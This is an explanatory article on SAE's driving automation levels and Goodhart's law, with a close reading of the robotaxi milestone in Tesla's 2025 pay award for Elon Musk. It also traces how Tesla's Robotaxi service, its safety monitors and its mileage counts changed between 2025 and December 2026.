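# Robotaxi milestones met in name: supervised and limited service counted as full autonomy

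## Driving automation levels, proxies and Goodhart's law

A robotaxi is a taxi meant to drive itself. Companies, investors, regulators and forecasters set milestones for robotaxis, often as a number in service by a certain year. A company can reach that number while its employees still watch the cars, drive them remotely or limit them to a few districts. Whether this meets the milestone depends on what its wording meant by a car that drives itself, and people use that phrase to mean several things.

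Two taxi rides across the same city can seem identical to their passengers. In both cars, the driver's seat is empty, the steering wheel turns by itself, and the car stops gently at the lights. The software in the first car does all the driving, so it has to detect a child stepping off the kerb and bring the car to a safe stop if a camera fails. The second car runs similar software, but an employee in an office watches the road through its cameras, and the company relies on that employee to brake when the software misses something. If the employee's attention wandered, nobody would be properly watching the second car.

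### The driving task, the fallback and the operating domain

Engineers usually describe that difference using J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE, an association of engineers in the car, truck and aircraft industries, first issued the standard in 2014 and has revised it three times, most recently in April 2021 with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Catalogues still listed SAE's 2021 edition as active in August 2026. Work on a successor to ISO's version began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, but no new edition had come out by autumn 2026.

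SAE calls what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic the "dynamic driving task": steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road and recognising what is on it, responding, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The task does not include choosing the destination or departure time, so a car is no less automated when a person or a dispatch computer sends it somewhere.

The fallback is the response when the system cannot keep driving, either because something has failed or because the car is leaving the conditions it was designed for. Either a person takes over the driving, or a person or the system brings the car to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. A typical example is pulling onto the shoulder with the hazard lights flashing. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, and a system may have one without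 the other.

A system's operating domain (SAE's full term is "operational design domain") is the set of places, speeds, hours and weather in which its maker designed it to drive. It can be as small as in one of SAE's examples, a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, by day, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

The six levels follow from who does which part.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
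|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
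| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

In ordinary speech "driver assistance" covers Level 2 as well as Level 1, although SAE keeps the name for Level 1.

### From Level 2 to Level 4

Level 2 and Level 4 systems both steer, accelerate and brake. The levels differ in who watches the road and who deals with failure, which a passenger cannot feel. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind J3016, gave General Motors' Super Cruise as an example in *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), an SAE International interview about the new edition. Super Cruise lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, but it is still Level 2 because the driver must keep monitoring the road and be ready to take over with or without notice. A camera trained on the driver's face enforces this rule.

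A Level 3 system does all the driving within its domain, so the person in the driver's seat may stop watching but must respond to a request to take over. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves where there is an empty shoulder, but they remain Level 3 because they would need the human on a bridge with no shoulder. A Level 4 system must be capable of its own fallback throughout its domain, so everyone aboard is a passenger and may sleep.

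A smoother ride can even make the human driver's job harder. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, argues on his blog, Safe Autonomy, that drivers relieved of steering stop paying attention, and that researchers have known this for decades. He points to fatal crashes in which cars with lane-keeping and automated speed control ran under lorries crossing the road. He recommends cameras that monitor the driver and software that will not run outside its operating domain.

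### A level as the maker's claim

SAE International holds that no test or set of tests can conclusively establish a car's level of driving automation. The manufacturer assigns the level to describe what it designed the system to do and what it expects of the person using it. A flow chart that SAE International drew up for designers in 2017 leads to a level through questions such as whether the feature needs the driver's supervision in normal operation and whether it relies on the driver when something goes wrong. These questions are about the manufacturer's intentions, so observers cannot answer them by watching the car.

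Bad performance does not change a system's level. A Level 5 system that meets a road it cannot handle stays Level 5. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts, for classification, as the person ready to take over. SAE also says that the numbers are not a ranking, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2, and that there is no Level 2.5.

A poor Level 4 system and an excellent Level 2 system can both exist. Airport people movers have run at Level 4 for decades on fixed courses behind barriers, but they would be useless on a city street. A Level 3 system that has to handle open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. A Level 2 system that takes its owner to work for a year without needing a correction is still Level 2 if its maker designed it for a driver who watches. The maker may have good reason to require a watching driver, since a year of commuting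 contains few of the rare events in which watching matters. SAE wants the level and the operating domain stated together because "Level 4" alone could describe an airport people mover or a taxi that covers a whole city.

A maker's claim can still be wrong. SAE accepts that an observer may object that a system falls short of Level 4 because it sometimes relies on a remote person for the fallback. Wendling adds that a company that sells a Level 2 feature as Level 3 risks serious liability, and that its competitors are likely to point this out. But to make such an objection, an outsider needs to know what the company's staff do day to day, and companies seldom disclose this.

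SAE considers it incorrect to classify a system designed for Level 4 as Level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it on public roads and intervenes when necessary. This is sensible for engineers, who need a name for what they are trying to build. But it means that the supervised taxi in the opening example could be a Level 2 product or a Level 4 prototype, depending on whether the company means to keep the employee in the finished service. A company could therefore truthfully meet a milestone of "Level 4 vehicles on public roads" with cars that people supervise constantly.

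### Remote assistance and remote driving

The 2021 edition introduced definitions for staff who support a car from a distance, which Wendling called one of the thorniest issues the committee tackled. In remote assistance, a distant person gives information or advice to a driverless car that meets a situation it cannot manage, and the system still does all the driving. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops because an object in its lane appears too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. In remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, or performs the fallback. SAE states that remote driving is not driving automation.

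Wendling illustrated the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 with a car that must cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle. If an employee steers it round with a joystick, she said, the car is Level 3. If the employee sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, it is Level 4. SAE's J3016 is a little less strict than her example suggests. It counts as Level 4 a campus delivery vehicle that breaks down, parks itself and then returns to its depot under a remote driver's control, because the vehicle had already performed its own fallback. Two careful readers could therefore classify the same fleet differently, depending on whether they saw joystick driving as part of the ordinary service or as a way to recover a stranded car.

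SAE also uses "remote" loosely. Its remote driver is anyone who can operate the car without sitting at its wheel and pedals, including a person in the back seat holding a key fob that stops the car when its button is released. A safety monitor (an employee who rides in the car to watch it and intervene) comes close to fitting this definition when sitting in the front passenger seat with a thumb on a stop button. The British Standards Institution's vocabulary, BSI (2023), is more explicit about monitoring. It counts a person beyond line of sight as driving remotely even if they only monitor the road, ready for immediate and safety-critical intervention.

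The distinction between remote assistance and remote driving matters for safety because it determines who must catch an error. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Koopman explains that remote assistants have no safety-critical duties, so the vehicle keeps full responsibility for driving safely. He thinks frequent calls for assistance might make a fleet expensive to run without making it dangerous. The danger is a car that misinterprets a situation, fails to detect that it has done so and never calls for help.

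### Criticisms of the levels

Koopman has also repeatedly criticized the levels themselves. In Streetsblog's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), he called them "hopeless" for educating the general public and reported that technologists, journalists and regulators kept misunderstanding them too. He would replace them with modes that make clear who is responsible for driving and for safety. In PAVE's *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*, he explains that the levels mostly reflect an engineering view rather than the driver's.

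Wendling replies that J3016 is an engineering standard, "not really aimed at the general public", and that SAE has published a simplified chart for everyone else. She describes the levels as a convention that could have been different but is comprehensive and coherent, and says people could not even have the argument without it. Her defence of the convention is good, but her point about the audience is weaker, because SAE lists usefulness in law, media and public discourse among the principles behind the document. Wendling also concedes that the committee found no correct way to draw the watching-and-responding part of the driving task on its public chart, although the difference between Level 2 and Level 4 depends on that part.

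Other complaints concern what the levels leave out. Koopman notes in a post on Safe Autonomy (2021) that a human driver has duties besides driving, such as making sure children wear their seat belts, and that someone must take over those duties when the driver is gone. In a later post on Safe Autonomy, he argues that a car could meet the definition of Level 3 and still need effective driver monitoring to be safe. This is consistent with SAE's description of J3016 as a set of definitions that imposes no requirements and implies no judgement about safety. The criticism therefore applies to people who treat a level as a safety grade.

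Carmakers and suppliers use "Level 2+" for systems that do more than a basic Level 2 product but still need the driver to watch. Wendling says there is no such thing and that there are "no in-betweens". Koopman would rather SAE defined the term, since the industry uses it anyway. He also warns in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur supervised Level 2 with driverless Level 4. That warning seems to me to favour Wendling's position, since an official intermediate level would make the blurring look legitimate.

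Another objection, from Technology and Society, is that the levels imply that progress means more autonomy, which does little to inform public decisions. SAE answers that the numbers are only names, but a scale that runs from "no" automation at 0 to "full" automation at 5 encourages people to read the levels as stages of progress. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) is more favorable and treats the successive revisions as a record of the field learning which distinctions it needed.

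### Three meanings of "full autonomy"

SAE advises against using the words "autonomous" and "self-driving". It notes that people use "self-driving" for a car with no driver present, a car that no person is driving, and a car whose software does any part of the driving. "Full autonomy" is also ambiguous, and in discussions of robotaxis it combines three things that can occur separately.

One proxy for full autonomy is that nobody from the company is in the car. This is what "driverless" means, and a passenger can check it by looking around, but it doesn't show whether someone elsewhere is steering. Under SAE's definitions, even a Level 3 vehicle can have nobody at the wheel, provided that a remote person is ready to take over.

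No SAE level requires a car to operate without any human help. J3016 provides for remote assistants at Level 5, the highest level, just as it does at Level 4, so a Level 5 car could still contact one when it can't work out how to get past a road crew.

Only a Level 5 car can drive anywhere, within reason. SAE accepts that such a car may stop in a white-out snowstorm, as a human driver would, and that legal barriers may keep it inside one country. But SAE says it is incorrect to describe a Level 4 service within one city centre as "full automation", because a person unable to drive still could not use it for all the trips that other people make by car. Božović (2026) places Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, at Level 4 and treats Level 5 as a further and much harder step.

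### Proxies, milestone definitions and Goodhart's law

People can't directly measure how far machines have replaced drivers, so they use proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for what they care about. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) lists familiar ones: clicks for what readers like, test scores for good teaching, arrests for crime. For robotaxis, the proxies include cars in service, miles driven and empty driver's seats. A milestone definition is the set of written conditions for counting a target as reached, and it usually relies on proxies like these. An empty driver's seat, for instance, is easy to verify from a photograph and is a decent sign of automation as long as nobody has a reason to put the supervisor somewhere else.

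Goodhart's law holds that a proxy tends to lose its link with the goal when people are rewarded for the proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks had turned monetary measures with a stable relationship to inflation into targets and, in most cases, the relationship had broken down. He claimed, in substance, that any statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Later writers have divided the law into four variants. Thomas and Uminsky give the example of the English health service, which set targets for emergency department waiting times in the 2000s. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency room, kept patients queuing in ambulances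 outside, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen in under four hours, but when researchers surveyed the patients, 69% said they had been.

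## Tesla's target of one million robotaxis, clause by clause

In September 2025 the directors of Tesla, the American maker of electric cars, granted the chief executive, Elon Musk, 423,743,904 shares that he can keep only if the company meets a set of targets within ten years. One target is "1 Million Robotaxis in Commercial Operation". Shareholders approved the grant on 6 November 2025, with about 77% voting in favour. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, contains the whole agreement. Most robotaxi targets reach the public as a line in a speech, but Tesla's lawyers defined the terms of this one, named the people who will judge the result and attached a reward. A reader can therefore check what a supervised or remotely driven fleet would earn Musk.

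### How Musk earns a tranche

The agreement divides the shares into 12 tranches of 35,311,992, each roughly 1% of the company. To earn a tranche, Musk must meet both a market value target for Tesla and a number of "operational milestones". The first tranche requires a market value of $2 trillion and any one of 12 milestones, the second requires $2.5 trillion and any two, and the last requires $8.5 trillion and all 12. Tully (2025), in *Elon Musk has started work toward his $1 trillion Tesla pay package*, compares this to a safe-deposit box that needs two keys. Tesla's average market value over six months and over the latest thirty days must both reach the target, so a brief jump in the share price is not enough.

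Eight of the operational milestones are levels of yearly profit (adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and some other items), from $50 billion to $400 billion. The other four are what the agreement calls product goals:

- 20 million Tesla vehicles delivered
- 10 million active subscriptions to FSD, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which car owners use as a supervised system
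- 1 million robots delivered
- 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation

Musk can meet the milestones in any order, and each counts the same. Once Tesla reaches a milestone or a market value, it is "forever deemed achieved". Tesla could run a million robotaxis for three months in 2031 and then take most of them off the road, and the milestone would still count toward a tranche in 2034. In Tully's similar example for market value, Tesla holds a value of $2 trillion for six months around 2031, later delivers its 20 millionth vehicle, and ends the decade at $1.95 trillion. Musk would still collect about $8.9 billion, while other shareholders would have made 5.9% a year.

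Musk gains only from any rise in the share price above $334.09, the price at the grant. He must remain an executive until at least March 2033 to own any of the shares outright. But he can vote the shares as soon as he earns them, and he wrote on X that the package was "not about 'compensation'" but about having enough influence over Tesla.

### What counts as a Robotaxi

The agreement defines a Robotaxi partly through FSD, which it defines as any "advanced driving system", whatever its marketing name, that can perform transportation tasks and provides "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions". It does not define "similar" or mention any of SAE's levels. In an October 2025 Reuters review of the award, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, William Widen, a University of Miami law professor who specialises in autonomous driving, called "advanced driving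 system" a "made-up term" with no standard meaning in the industry. A system that steers through a city while its owner watches the road could easily qualify as FSD under this definition.

A Robotaxi is a vehicle that uses FSD to offer transportation services "without a human driver in the vehicle". The definition names the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, as an example. It does not define "human driver", and because its only condition about people concerns those inside the car, a vehicle can qualify even if staff watch or steer it from an office. Later models also count if Tesla intends them to do substantially what a Robotaxi does. SAE's levels likewise depend on the maker's intention.

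The milestone requires Tesla, or others acting on its behalf, to commercially operate a daily average of at least one million Robotaxis over three consecutive months as part of a transportation service. It sets no minimum for rides per car, service area or hours, and no standard for reliability or safety. The service does not have to carry people, so delivery vans could count. The agreement also does not define "commercially operated", so it is unclear whether a car that waits in the app all day without a customer counts.

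The size of the target makes up for some of this. Tully noted in November 2025 that Waymo, then the largest operator, had about 2,000 cars on the road. A company could not find paying customers for a million taxis in a few districts, and it could hardly make money while paying a million employees to watch one car each. It might make money with one supervisor for every ten cars, which the definition would allow. The agreement also requires the directors to adjust a product goal if Tesla buys a company whose products or services could count towards it.

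### Subscriptions, vehicles and robots

The robotaxi goal is the strictest of the product goals about automation. The subscription goal requires an average of ten million FSD subscriptions over three months, but the definition of a subscription is generous. Someone who buys the software outright with a single payment counts as a subscriber from then on, and a customer with two subscriptions counts twice. The agreement excludes free trials and subscriptions that Tesla pays for itself, but it sets no minimum price and does not require anyone to use the software.

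Tesla already applies this definition. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a report to investors, lists 1.48 million "Active FSD Subscriptions", including one-off purchases, and notes that they were counted in accordance with the award. A footnote elsewhere in the update warns that FSD (Supervised) needs active supervision by a driver and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". The goal's definition asks for "autonomous or similar functionality", and the words "or similar" allow Tesla to count software that it describes as not autonomous.

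苏 (2026), in the Tencent News report *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, put the figure at 1.74 million by the end of September, 67% more than a year before. If that growth continued, Tesla would pass ten million early in 2030 without removing the driver from any car. The experts Reuters consulted thought a lower price might get Tesla there sooner. FSD then cost $8,000 outright or $99 a month, while BYD, Tesla's leading Chinese rival, offered a similar system free.

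The vehicle goal has little to do with automation. It includes every car Tesla has ever delivered, a total that had passed ten million by October 2026. Tesla delivered about 1.74 million cars in the four quarters to September 2026. At that pace, the total would reach the target of 20 million around the middle of 2032, more than three years before the deadline.

The agreement defines a "Bot" as any robot, or other physical product "with mobility using artificial intelligence", made by or for Tesla, excluding vehicles. It names Optimus, the humanoid robot that Musk has long promised, as an example but does not require a human shape. A million robot vacuum cleaners made by or for Tesla would meet the definition. Christian Rokseth, an analyst at the research firm Humanoid.guide, told Reuters that the wording was "totally vague" and that investors were expecting a humanoid.

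One car can also count towards three goals at once. In the agreement's example, a delivered Tesla with a paid FSD subscription goes into service as a Robotaxi and counts as a vehicle, a subscription and a robotaxi. A company-owned Cybercab would count towards only two, because Tesla cannot pay for its own subscriptions.

### Six test cases

The table shows how the literal wording of the Robotaxi definition applies to six arrangements a company might use. It does not yet account for the directors' power to interpret that wording.

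| Arrangement | Does the car count? | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| An employee sits in the driver's seat while FSD drives | No | There is a human driver in the vehicle |
| A safety monitor sits in the front passenger seat | Open | The agreement does not define "human driver" |
| An employee watches from a car that follows | Yes | The condition covers only people in the vehicle |
| Staff drive the car remotely | Open | No driver is in the vehicle, but the car must use FSD |
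| A customer's own car works on Tesla's network with nobody at the wheel | Yes | Others may operate cars on Tesla's behalf |
| A Level 4 car serves a few districts | Yes | FSD need work only under "specified driving conditions" |

The agreement is stricter than SAE's levels because it disqualifies any car with an employee at the wheel, whatever its maker designed it to do. Tesla uses the word "Robotaxi" more loosely when it describes its service. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, Tesla counted seven metropolitan areas where Robotaxi was live, including the San Francisco Bay Area, which the same update lists with a "Safety Driver".

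The monitor in the passenger seat is the hardest case. Four specialists in autonomous vehicles told Reuters that the wording could allow for people who control the cars remotely or from the passenger seat, as Tesla's employees were doing in Austin at the time. The ordinary meaning of "driver", the person at the wheel, supports that reading. But a monitor who is expected to stop the car in an emergency is doing part of the driver's job. Tesla's footnote on how it counts deliveries for the award is also evidence against that reading, because it adds "unsupervised Robotaxis", and Tesla uses "unsupervised" to mean driving without a safety monitor in the car. The footnote does not bind the directors, but it would make it awkward for them to count monitored cars later.

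Whether a car that is sometimes driven remotely counts as using FSD depends largely on how often that happens. A car that drives itself all week and once needs a remote employee to steer it out of a car park plainly uses FSD, while one that a remote employee steers from pick-up to drop-off may not. The agreement does not set the share of the driving that the software must do. Tesla's service already includes a small amount of remote driving. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), Musk said in December 2026 that staff move stuck vehicles remotely.

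Customers' cars could matter most for reaching a million, since Tesla would not have to own them. The agreement's triple-counting example only makes sense if they are eligible. A car would not qualify if its owner sat at the wheel and carried passengers with FSD switched on, because the car would have a driver. Tesla executives said in October 2026 that they expected to open unsupervised FSD to some customers around mid-2027 (郭, 2026, *特斯拉利润暴跌4成！马斯克也坐不住了，连放七大招*).

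### When regulation excuses a missed goal

Musk could earn tranches without a million robotaxis, subscriptions or robots if a "Covered Event" gets in the way. The agreement defines this as any event or change beyond Tesla's control that has a substantial adverse impact on its ability to reach one of those three goals. Examples include wars, pandemics and natural disasters, as well as laws, regulations and "other governmental action or inaction" that prohibit or restrict FSD, robots or robotaxis. The provision does not apply to the vehicle goal.

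A Covered Event has no effect until September 2028, three years after the grant, and Musk must still be working as an executive. Tesla's one-year average market value must also reach the level required for the tranche, in addition to the usual six-month and thirty-day averages. If these conditions are met, Musk can earn the tranche "despite not meeting the required number of Operational Milestones".

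It is unclear how much this clause excuses. Its heading mentions only product goals, and it would be odd if a ban on robotaxis excused a missed profit target. But the operative sentence refers to operational milestones in general, which include profit targets, and under another clause, headings are only for convenience and should not guide interpretation. Musk's lawyers could argue that a Covered Event can excuse missed profit targets too, while shareholders' lawyers could answer that the event has to harm a particular product goal and so should excuse only that goal.

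The clause is defensible, since Tesla cannot control whether a government bans cars without steering wheels, and a chief executive should not lose his pay because of a ban. But regulators often restrict a robotaxi because they doubt it is safe enough, and an unsafe product is partly the company's fault. The clause has no exception for restrictions that a company brings on itself, so the directors would have to decide what "outside of the Company's control" means. They may have to do so soon. The US road-safety regulator sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, and granted only a 30-day extension for the answers, according to 苏. If that inquiry led to restrictions, Musk could cite them as a Covered Event.

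### Who decides

A tranche counts only after Tesla's board or a board committee certifies that the company has met the milestones. A majority of the disinterested directors who vote must agree, so Musk does not certify his own pay. He can ask for an assessment in writing, and the directors may not unreasonably withhold or delay approval.

These directors have "final authority to interpret, count and calculate" when deciding whether Tesla has met an operational milestone. They must act in good faith and "consistent with the intended objectives" of the agreement as well as its terms, which weakens the purely literal readings in the table. The board told shareholders that Musk would have to "completely transform Tesla and society as we know it" to earn the full award. If Tesla presented a million cars that employees steered from offices, the directors would have to explain how counting them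 fitted the stated purpose, and they could easily defend a refusal.

The same wording also protects a lenient decision, because decisions the directors make in good faith are final and binding on everyone concerned, and the directors are not personally liable for them. A shareholder who thought the board had counted the wrong cars would probably have to sue on the company's behalf. Tesla's bylaws allow such suits only from holders of at least 3% of the shares, worth about $50 billion at December 2026 prices. At the meeting that approved the award, shareholders voted down a proposal to repeal this threshold.

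The good-faith requirement makes a blatant trick unlikely, but it does little to resolve doubtful cases. A director could honestly believe that a monitor in the passenger seat is not a driver, and no outside body would check. A more precise definition would have left less to the directors' judgement.

### What a narrow success would pay

Reuters calculated that meeting any two product goals and reaching a market value of $2.5 trillion would earn Musk $26.4 billion. The two tranches total 70.6 million shares. With about 3.53 billion Tesla shares in all, a value of $2.5 trillion is about $708 a share, which is $374 above the starting price of $334. Meeting three product goals and reaching $3 trillion would earn him $54.6 billion. Musk could collect either sum without putting a driverless car on the road, since the goals for vehicles, subscriptions and robots would be enough.

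The first step looks even easier. Tesla would meet the vehicle goal by selling 1.2 million cars a year, half a million fewer than it sold in 2024. If its market value also reached $2 trillion in 2035, Musk would receive $8.2 billion. That would require Tesla's shares to rise by 6.4% a year, less than the S&P 500's average of 8.5% over the previous thirty years. Matthew Wansley, who teaches at Cardozo School of Law, told Reuters, "If I were Musk's personal employment lawyer, I would like these definitions."

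Tesla and Musk did not answer Reuters' questions. A spokesperson for the board replied that the package was worth nothing to Musk until the company's value had nearly doubled and Tesla had met an operational milestone. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management, which holds Tesla shares, accepted that the language was loose but expected investors to hold Musk to the larger promise, because he would be "in trouble" if people began to suspect a trick. Kevin Murphy, a finance professor who was an expert witness for Tesla in the dispute over Musk's 2018 pay, agreed that the lowest goals were not very ambitious. He thought they would not satisfy shareholders or matter much to Musk, who cares more about technical achievements.

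Munster's argument is the best of these replies because it explains how the two conditions could work together. If Tesla filled its quota with cars that nobody considered self-driving, investors might sell, and the market value would fall below the step. This works only if investors can see how the cars operate. It also assumes that the share price follows what Tesla has built, but Morningstar analyst Seth Goldstein told Reuters that much of Tesla's value already depended on products that did not yet exist. Tully goes further, arguing that Musk can push the price up with promises alone. A market-value step also counts permanently once it is reached, so investors would have to notice the problem before the six-month average reached it.

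### Where the target stands in December 2026

Tesla reported in May 2026 that Musk had earned none of the agreement's 12 tranches, and that the $158 billion it attributed to him for 2025 was an accounting value, according to IANS's *Tesla shareholders to vote on Musk board seat* (2026). On 3 December 2026 Tesla's market value was about $1.68 trillion, according to 刘's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026). It would have to rise by about 19% and stay at that level for months to reach the first step.

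The robotaxi fleet is far below a million. Tesla's cars had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver by the end of September 2026, according to 苏. A million cars would match that total by driving about three kilometres each. Tesla's Texas factory can build somewhat more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year. At that rate a million would take up to eight years, though Tesla also uses ordinary Model Ys as Robotaxis and could expand the factory.

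In April 2019 Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. He was counting customers' cars, which he thought a software update would turn into robotaxis almost overnight. The 2025 agreement gives him until September 2035 to reach the same number. Its target is stricter in one respect, since the cars must be working in a commercial service, not merely able to. But the forecast was easy to judge when 2020 ended and the cars did not drive themselves, whereas the result under the agreement could depend on how the directors read the word "driver".

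A merger may also remove the milestone before anyone has to interpret it. Musk said in October 2026 that Tesla and SpaceX, his rocket company, had set up board committees to discuss one. *Musk's pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger* (Kirkham, 2026) reported that a deal could give him the voting control he wants without his meeting any of the milestones. If the deal counted as a change in control, his pay agreement would drop all 12 operational milestones and the directors would look only at Tesla's value in the deal. At $2 trillion or more, Musk would earn the first tranche even if Tesla had no robotaxis. At the December price, he would earn nothing and forfeit the unearned tranches. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders on 3 December that the talks were progressing but the companies had not reached an agreement.

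## What Tesla's Robotaxi service consisted of, 2025 to December 2026

Tesla opened a taxi service called Robotaxi in June 2025, three months before its directors defined the word in Musk's pay agreement. For most of the following year, nearly every car carried a Tesla employee who watched the road or sat at the wheel. By December 2026 Tesla was carrying passengers with no employee aboard in eight cities in Texas and Florida. Tesla used the same name throughout, so a statement about "Robotaxi" is unclear without a date and a city.

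### Austin and the Bay Area in 2025

The service began on 22 June 2025 in a small part of Austin, Texas, around the city centre and South Congress Avenue. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) put the first fleet at about a dozen cars, and Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* gives 10 to 12. Nobody sat in the driver's seat, but a safety monitor rode in the front passenger seat, ready to press a switch that would stop the car. According to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*, a monitor was aboard for every mile the Austin cars had driven by October 2025.

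When Tesla added motorways that September, it moved the monitor to the driver's seat for trips that used them and called this a cautious first step. For a time, the monitor's seat depended on the route, though the service had the same name.

Tesla's second market, the San Francisco Bay Area, was even less like a driverless taxi service than the first, because an employee sat at the wheel. The service opened in the third quarter of 2025. Tesla's letter to shareholders reported a "ride-hailing service in the Bay Area using Robotaxi technology", wording that Newsio (2025) criticised as an attempt to pass the service off as a Robotaxi launch. On a call with investors the same day, Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said the company still had "someone in the driver's seat due to regulations" there. According to a footnote in a later Tesla update, the Bay Area cars run on FSD (Supervised),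 so any Uber driver with a Tesla and an FSD subscription could have offered technically the same service.

Musk's forecasts for the end of 2025 shrank as the date approached. In July he expected Tesla's autonomous taxis to be available to about half the US population by then. In October, according to VectorShift's summary of the call, he expected them to be in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas, subject to approvals, with no safety drivers in at least large parts of Austin. At the end of December, Tesla was operating in two areas and had not given the public any rides without an employee in the car.

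### The first rides without a monitor

Musk announced on 22 January 2026 that Tesla had begun carrying passengers in Austin with no safety monitor. These were the service's first cars that were driverless in the ordinary sense. Videos of some early rides showed another Tesla following the taxi. Such a chase car lets an employee watch from close behind, while the taxi itself looks unsupervised. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) noted that Waymo's cars ran with neither monitors nor chase cars.

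The driverless part of the fleet was still tiny in mid-March, eight weeks after the announcement, when the car news site Electrek (2026) found that Tesla was operating one driverless car at a time in a small section of its Austin service area. Monitors rode in the other cars. The claim that Tesla offered rides without a monitor in Austin was accurate that spring, but almost every customer rode with one.

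In April Tesla started driverless rides in Dallas and Houston. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) listed all three Texas cities as "Ramping Unsupervised". That label could apply to a city with one driverless car or five hundred, and it doesn't show how many cars there still had a monitor. The update also reported that paid Robotaxi miles had nearly doubled from the previous quarter. Since Electrek had found only one driverless car operating in mid-March, almost all of that growth must have come from cars with an employee inside.

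### From six cities to eight

Tesla launched in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July 2026, this time without monitors from the start. On 22 July its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the fleet had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities in two states, Fox Business reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Tesla also counted a seventh metropolitan area, the Bay Area, where employees were still driving.

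Austin, the oldest market, seems to have completed the change to cars without monitors in August. Data on Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that combines riders' reports with public records, suggested that cars with monitors had disappeared from the city. Bonk (2026) was cautious about this in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, and Tesla had not announced when the last monitor left. Two weeks later, James (2026) wrote in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that most operations outside the Bay Area ran without monitors, so some may still have had them.

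Tesla put the Cybercab into service in Austin on 3 September and later in Dallas, and Miami is due to get it on 10 December. The Cybercab has no driver's seat, but an employee could still ride as a passenger with a stop button, taking up one of its two seats.

According to 刘, the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida by the shareholder meeting of 3 December 2026. Musk had forecast eight to ten areas for the end of 2025, so Tesla reached the bottom of his range about a year late. The eight cities were a greater achievement than the forecast required, though, because eight areas with safety drivers in most of them would have met it.

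### How Tesla counts miles

Tesla and its executives have published several mileage totals for Robotaxi. They described the totals in different terms, although the figures look like a single running count.

| Date | Miles | What the miles were, as described | Employee in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Over 250,000, Austin | "Without anyone in the driver's seat" | Monitor |
| October 2025 | Over 1 million, Bay Area | Driven with someone in the driver's seat | Driver |
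| 22 July 2026 | 380,000 | Unsupervised | None |
| 3 September 2026 | 1 million | Unsupervised | None |
| 30 September 2026 | Nearly 2 million | Driverless | None |
| 18 October 2026 | About 3.1 million | Covered by the first Robotaxi safety report | Probably none |
| 2 December 2026 | 10 million | "Autonomous" | Not stated |

In October 2025, Elluswamy accurately described a quarter of a million miles in Austin as driven without anyone in the driver's seat. The summary at the head of Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) called those miles "unsupervised". By the meaning Tesla gave the word in 2026, none of the miles driven by then were unsupervised.

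Tesla's quarterly letters use another measure, "Cumulative Paid Robotaxi Miles". The chart in the letter for the second quarter of 2026 has a scale running to 2.5 million in steps of half a million, so the total was probably above 2 million. If so, the 380,000 unsupervised miles announced with the same results were at most about a fifth of it. The chart does not separate miles with an employee from miles without one.

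The paid total is also hard to reconcile with what executives said on the calls. Fortune (2026) reported about 700,000 paid miles through November 2025, but a month earlier the executives' figures for Austin and the Bay Area already totaled more than 1.25 million. Either the executives included miles without a paying passenger, such as test drives and trips to the next pick-up, or the 700,000 left out the Bay Area.

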